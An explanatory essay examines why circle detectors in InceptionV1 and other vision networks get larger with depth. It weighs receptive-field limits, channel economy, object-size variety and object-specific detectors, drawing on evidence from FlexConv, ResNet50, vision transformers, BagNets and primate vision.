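Perzanowski and Lindeberg designed their later layers to respond to larger patterns. InceptionV1's designers did not impose this order, so something else must explain why its small-circle detectors come first. The obvious explanation is that receptive fields grow with depth. Relearning small circles in later layers may also bring no benefit, since an earlier layer already detects them. Photographs show round things at every size, so it is useful for a network to have the same detector at several sizes. Alternatively, the large "circle" detectors may really be wheel and cup detectors that only look like copies of the small ones.

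### Edges, textures, parts and objects

In the usual account, early layers detect edges, and later layers detect textures, then parts, then whole objects. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) illustrated this account with influential pictures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They trained an eight-layer variant of AlexNet on ImageNet and picked channels at random. For each channel, they took the nine strongest activations and traced each back through the network to the pattern in the photograph that caused it. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had channels for whole objects such as keyboards.

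A dog face is both larger and more complex than an edge, so comparing their detectors can't separate size from complexity, but comparing circle detectors of different sizes can. If the large circle detector in mixed4a is a scaled-up copy of the small one in mixed3a, it covers more of the image but detects an equally simple shape. In that case, features in deeper layers can be larger, more complex or both, so a feature's layer alone doesn't show how abstract it is.

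Late layers contain plenty of simple features. Olah and colleagues found units that detect one hue surrounded by its opposite as late as the seventh or eighth layer of InceptionV1. Zeiler and Fergus displayed a layer 5 channel that responded to grass in the background. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, a 2018 study of an AlexNet trained without labels, found larger textures in deeper layers, as expected, but some filters in the last convolutional layer seemed only to repeat textures that earlier layers had captured.

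Depthwise-separable networks depart further from the usual account because their spatial filters stay general at every depth. Babaiee and colleagues also found that filters taken from a network trained on one dataset work well in a network for another. Features specific to dogs or keyboards must therefore come mostly from the step that mixes the channels. ConvNeXt, a network of this type, has four stages and an initial stride of 4 pixels, according to Lindeberg and colleagues. If the stride doubles between stages, the outermost cells of the same 7 by 7 filter are 24 pixels apart in the first stage and 192 in the last.

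Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured complexity directly. They extracted 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50 and tested how well a linear readout could recover each one from every earlier layer. Their score was

complexity = 1 − average over layers of the information a linear readout recovers

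The later a feature becomes readable, the higher its complexity score. Colours, lines and blurred backgrounds were among the simplest features, and whiskers, insect legs, ears and curves were among the most complex, although all of them came from the same late layer.

The high score for curves is odd, because InceptionV1 already has curve detectors in its third convolutional layer. If ResNet50 also detects curves early and passes them on, a linear readout should find them in its early layers. The late curves may be larger than the early ones, or belong to particular objects, but the study did not sort features by size. The score can also overstate complexity, since an early layer may contain a feature in a form that a linear readout can't recover.

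### What the receptive field can and can't explain

The receptive field's limit on circle size explains much of the rise in size with depth, without any assumption about training. Suppose each layer had circle detectors with diameters spread evenly from 5 pixels up to the limit of its field. The limit alone would then make the average diameter rise from 12 pixels in conv2d2 to 32 in mixed3a, 48 in mixed3b and 88 in mixed4a.

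In this example, mixed4a would still contain some very small circle detectors. If small circles are detected in early layers and large ones in later layers, such detectors should be rare in mixed4a, and the upper limit cannot explain why they would be.

The spacing of the grid may explain part of why sizes rise with depth, though this is an inference from the spacings worked out earlier, not a published finding. Neighbouring cells of a mixed4a kernel are 16 pixels apart, so a ring with a radius of 8 pixels fits within the centre cell. The kernel can add up curves of every orientation there, but it would respond just as strongly if the arch were at the bottom and the bowl at the top. A late layer can therefore detect a small ring reliably only if an earlier layer has already detected it and passed on the result.

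A better test is to let training set the width of each layer's kernels. Romero, Bruintjes and colleagues (2021), in *FlexConv*, built networks whose kernels could be as wide as the image, even in the first layer. They multiplied each kernel by a bell-shaped mask and learned the mask's width along with the weights. They also removed the pooling layers inside the network, so the grid did not become coarser with depth.

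The versions with three, five and seven blocks all learned very small kernels in the early layers and larger ones in later layers, though they could have learned the opposite order. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide, a version with learned kernel widths scored 92.2%. The same design scored 89.5% with every kernel fixed at 3 pixels and 78.0% with every kernel fixed at 33 pixels.

This is the best evidence that the order from small to large is useful in itself and not just a side effect of a fixed layout, but it has two weaknesses. Romero and colleagues started all the masks small because this worked better in preliminary tests. That choice favours small kernels, although it doesn't by itself explain why the later ones grew more. Also, a wide kernel need not detect a large shape, so the result concerns the width of each layer's kernels, not the sizes of the circles they detect.

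In a fully connected network, every first-layer unit receives the whole image. Olah and colleagues wrote that when such a network learns a visual task, its first layer contains the same striped patches repeated at different positions, angles and sizes. The first layer of one version of InceptionV1 also has many filters that differ mainly in angle, size and hue. So several sizes of a simple pattern can develop in the same layer if they all fit in its units' receptive fields. The same may be true of circles, which would fit Olah and colleagues' remark that the sizes are only "usually" in different layers.

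### Passing a small circle on

Each layer has a limited number of channels. If mixed3a already detects small circles, a later layer can keep that information with a single positive weight at the centre of a kernel. Rebuilding the same circle from curve detectors would take up a channel that could detect a new shape. On this view, late layers lack small-circle detectors because their channels are more useful for detecting other things.

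If this explanation is right, any small circle detector in a late layer should receive most of its input from a small circle detector in the previous layer, rather than from a ring of curve detectors. Widening the late layers should also bring back some small circle detectors, because channels would be less scarce. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

There is good evidence that networks with shortcuts pass simple features on to later layers. Fel and colleagues compared the shortcut and main path of every ResNet50 block with the final values of the 100 simplest and 100 most complex features. After the third block, the shortcut carried nearly all the information about the simple features. Both paths built up the complex features gradually.

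InceptionV1 has no shortcuts, so it must use a channel in every layer to pass on a small circle. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests that networks will carry a simple feature through every layer if the task requires it. In that study, convolutional networks without shortcuts learned to output several properties of an image at once, including its colour and shape. At the final pooling layer, they represented colour, which a single pixel can reveal, far more strongly than the other properties. Unlike colour in that study, a small circle is not something InceptionV1 has to output, so it can drop the circle once a later unit has used it to detect an eye, for example.

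If detecting a feature early takes less computation, useful features should also move to earlier layers during training. In ResNet50, the features that mattered most for its decisions did become readable at earlier layers as training went on. Fel and colleagues compared this to sediment settling.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, found a similar drift in a vision transformer. They trained sparse autoencoders on each layer at many checkpoints and tracked the layer where each feature was easiest to detect. Features changed layers mostly early in training, and moved to earlier layers more often than to later ones. However, the study used the transformer's summary of the whole image, not its activity at each position, so it provides little evidence about local shapes such as circles.

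### Round things at every distance

Wheels and other round things appear in photographs at many sizes, so training should reward circle detectors of many sizes. This explains why a network would have copies of the same detector, which neither the receptive field nor the resources each channel uses can explain, but not why their sizes rise with depth. A layer with a wide enough receptive field could contain detectors of every size.

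The other families in InceptionV1 also seem to match how things vary in photographs. Olah and colleagues found that rotated copies are very common in early layers but less prominent in the middle ones, where left-right mirror pairs take over, including detectors for dog snouts. This is plausibly because edges occur at every angle, while dogs face left or right and are rarely upside down. Distance changes the apparent size of both edges and dogs, so by this reasoning dog detectors should come in several sizes too. Their examples from later layers include short and long snouts, but no dog head at two sizes.

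One way to test this explanation would be to retrain InceptionV1 on photographs cropped and resized so that each object fills the same share of the image, then measure the circle detectors with drawn rings. If variety in object size causes the copies, the new network should have circle detectors of fewer sizes. Several sizes would probably remain, because an object of fixed size still has parts of different sizes, such as a car's wheels and headlights. Jansson and Lindeberg found that their digit networks failed on sizes missing from training, which fits the prediction, but they did not look for detectors inside those networks.

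### Wheels, cups and eyes

InceptionV1 was trained only to name the object in a photograph, and some apparent shape detectors in mixed4a, such as the cup detector 4a:406, are really object detectors. The researchers who sorted the channels in mixed3a listed small circles together with eyes. The family could therefore consist of an eye detector, a button detector and a wheel detector whose visualisations all happen to show a ring. These would not be copies of one circle detector, and their sizes would rise with depth because wheels are larger than eyes and more complicated to recognise.

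If this view is right, a plain drawn ring should excite a late unit much less than a photograph of its preferred object. Adding spokes to the ring should increase a wheel detector's response, and adding a handle should increase a cup detector's. A real detector of large circles, however, should respond about equally to a plate, a clock and a wheel of the same size, after allowing for differences in contrast.

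The published wiring counts somewhat against the view, since the large circle unit in mixed4a combines curve detectors in the same general pattern as the small one. But a wheel detector would also need curve detectors to detect the rim, so the test is how much of the unit's input comes from features other than curves. A unit could also be partly both, such as a larger copy of the small circle detector that responds somewhat more to wheels than to plates.

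*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces the step from shape to object in more detail, using a transformer that recognised a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. Features for green dominate the early layers. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6 and lead to more specific ones for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature for Granny Smiths appears at layer 9. The circuit for a light switch also contains rounded-shape features in layers 6 and 7. In both examples, the network represents round shapes separately for a couple of layers before tying them to particular objects. If InceptionV1 works similarly, its late circle detectors may be a mixture of some that respond to the shape alone and others tied to particular objects, so each would need testing separately.

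### Transformers, which can look anywhere

Vision transformers are a useful test because their architecture doesn't limit early layers to small shapes. A typical one cuts the image into patches 16 pixels wide. In every layer, attention heads let each patch collect information from other patches, near or far, so even the first layer can combine opposite sides of the image. If a hard limit on the receptive field were the only reason sizes rise with depth, a transformer could detect large circles as early as small ones.

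*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, measured the average distance over which each attention head draws information from the image. Some heads covered most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others stayed local, and the average distance grew with depth. Local attention was less pronounced when a convolutional network processed the image first, which suggests that local heads do a similar job to early convolutions. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) supports this with its finding that the most local heads in the first block produced the activity most similar to that of ResNet's lower layers.

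The growth with depth is not universal. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compared transformers trained in different ways and found more long-range attention heads in the first few layers, then shorter attention distances around layers 3 to 6. The distances rose again in later layers of networks trained with labels or by comparing images. MAE and BEiT, two networks trained to reconstruct images, still had a mixture of short-range and long-range heads near the last layer.

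Attention distance doesn't seem to determine the size of shapes directly. If it did, these networks should detect large shapes first, then smaller ones, which doesn't fit the known features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports labels for 6,600 features, 200 from each layer studied in three transformers. It found mostly small patterns within single patches in the early layers, and objects and other meaningful categories in the later ones. Curve detectors were already present in the second layer.

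One of the earliest features detects L-shaped corners. It responds when the corner lines up with the patch grid but fails when the same corner straddles several patches, even though the first layer can in principle collect information from all of them. Evidently, a layer that can collect information from distant patches can't necessarily assemble a shape from it.

The early long-range heads may be matching colours rather than tracing outlines. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes a transformer that treats every pixel as its own patch. Some of its early attention maps already pick out the foreground object, which might be possible from colour alone. The network also attended more to small groups of nearby pixels in its early layers, so the tendency to start small doesn't depend on 16-pixel patches.

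A layer's attention distance also doesn't account for what earlier layers have already collected. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), a study of video transformers, kept either the shorter-range or the longer-range half of the attention heads, then altered one spot in the input and measured the effect far away. The distant effect was stronger with the long-range half in early layers, but the short-range half gradually overtook it with depth. Short steps through many layers can thus carry information across the image, as they do in a convolutional network.

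As of December 2026, no published study appears to have sorted a transformer's features by the size of shape they prefer. The 6,600 labels can't be used to do this, because their category for shapes covers only circles, rectangles and similar shapes that fit within a patch. A detector of large circles would have had to go in another category. The researchers also drew their test curves inside single patches, which limits the curves to about 16 pixels in a network with 16-pixel patches.

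The rings of 12, 40 and 120 pixels used earlier would make a good test. A 12-pixel ring can fit inside one patch, a 40-pixel ring spans at least three, and a 120-pixel ring at least eight. An experimenter could show each ring at different positions on the patch grid and record the first layer with features selective for each size. If features for large rings appear later even here, the order can't be due only to a hard limit on receptive field size. In the apple and light-switch circuits, round shapes appear several layers after the first curves, which hints at this result, but nobody measured the size of those shapes.

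### Networks that never see far

The opposite approach is to keep the receptive field small however deep the network is. BagNets, which resemble ResNets, have fields of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels. No neuron in a BagNet can detect a 40-pixel ring, so extra depth can make features more complex but not much larger.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested BagNets on pairs of images made from the same puzzle pieces, which show one object in one arrangement and a different object in another. A network has to use the arrangement to recognise both objects, and BagNets scored close to chance. In networks that did well, responses changed from being dominated by local parts to depending on how the parts fitted together, and the researchers traced this change to long-range interactions.

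Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez controlled the comparison more tightly in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*. Their narrow-field networks had the same number of layers and kernels as AlexNet and differed only in field size. The table shows how well each network named ImageNet objects. It also shows how well the activity of each network's last convolutional layer indicated, after further training, whether an image contained a contour made of separate short stripes. Guessing would score 50% on the contour task.

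| Field at the last convolutional layer (pixels) | Objects | Contours |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 46% | 52% |
| 17 | 49% | 57% |
| 31 | 54% | 62% |
| 33 | 54% | 71% |
| 195 (AlexNet) | about 56% | 89% |
| 195 (AlexNet, half the usual training) | 50% | 89% |

Doshi and colleagues concluded that receptive fields that widen gradually are particularly well suited to joining local pieces into a long contour. The half-trained AlexNet rules out the idea that better contour detection simply comes from better object recognition. The narrow-field networks also had later layers that covered the whole image, so a wide final view isn't enough. A large ring is also a long contour, so the advantage of gradual widening helps explain why a network would build large circles step by step.

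On object classification, a network whose convolutional layers had receptive fields of at most 33 pixels scored only about two percentage points below AlexNet. Detectors for large circles can therefore add little to ImageNet accuracy beyond what a network could get from small details. This weakens the argument that training on photographs strongly favors copies of a detector at every size, at least for the large sizes. The networks with small receptive fields could learn substitutes during training, though, so InceptionV1 may still use its large-circle detectors.

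Before the additional training, AlexNet's best layer reached only 68% on contours, compared with up to 94% afterwards. The network's layout made long contours detectable, but training it to name objects did not make full use of this. The low score doesn't imply that its large circle detectors are poor, because circles in photographs usually have continuous rims, which are easier to follow than a row of separate stripes.

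BagNets could also help separate the explanations for why circle detectors get larger with depth. Once the receptive field reaches its maximum size, further layers can't detect larger circles. If later layers kept building new detectors for the same small circles out of curves, the need to save channels would matter less than it seems. If they only passed the circles on or combined them into eyes and buttons, that would support the idea that networks avoid learning a shape twice. No published study appears to have catalogued the circle detectors in a BagNet.

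### The primate visual pathway

Receptive fields also grow from stage to stage in the brain. Signals from the eye reach an area of the cortex called V1, then V2 and V4, and finally the inferotemporal cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to edges in a small part of the view, while many in the inferotemporal cortex respond to whole objects over a large part of it. The visual system evolved for tasks other than ImageNet classification, so this growth suggests that working from small to large is a good way to process images in general.

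The likeness between image classifiers and the brain's visual system is closest at the first stages. Lindeberg and colleagues point out that the mathematical filters they fitted to ConvNeXt also agree qualitatively with recordings from the retina and V1. Those recordings come from early stages of the visual system, but ConvNeXt uses such filters at every depth. In their 2026 study of InceptionV1's curve detectors, Fel and colleagues compared how a group of directions represents orientation with the codes in V1 and V2. Neither comparison addresses how the preferred size of a shape changes from stage to stage.

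To compare their networks with people more directly, Doshi and colleagues asked 78 participants which of two images contained a contour, and varied how sharply the contour turned from one stripe to the next. People did worse as the turns became sharper. An AlexNet trained on contours of all kinds did not show the same decline, and its correlation with human accuracy across image pairs was only 0.19. An AlexNet trained only on gentle turns of 20 degrees reached 0.77, close to the maximum of about 0.79 that the consistency of the human answers allows.

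Many theories attribute this ability to connections between neighbouring neurons in the early visual areas, or to feedback from later ones, but AlexNet has neither. Doshi and colleagues therefore suggest that later stages of human vision, which have wider receptive fields, may contribute more to this ability than those theories imply. The experiment shows that a purely forward pass can produce human-like results, but not that the brain does it this way. The network also needed special training on one kind of contour, and Doshi and colleagues don't propose that people learn this way.

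In the brain, receptive fields in each visual area are small near the centre of gaze and larger towards the edge of the view, so one area covers many sizes. In InceptionV1, a channel's receptive field is the same size everywhere except where the image border cuts it off. The brain may also need fewer copies of a circle detector, because most of the V4 neurons that El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy tested kept their shape preferences at different sizes.
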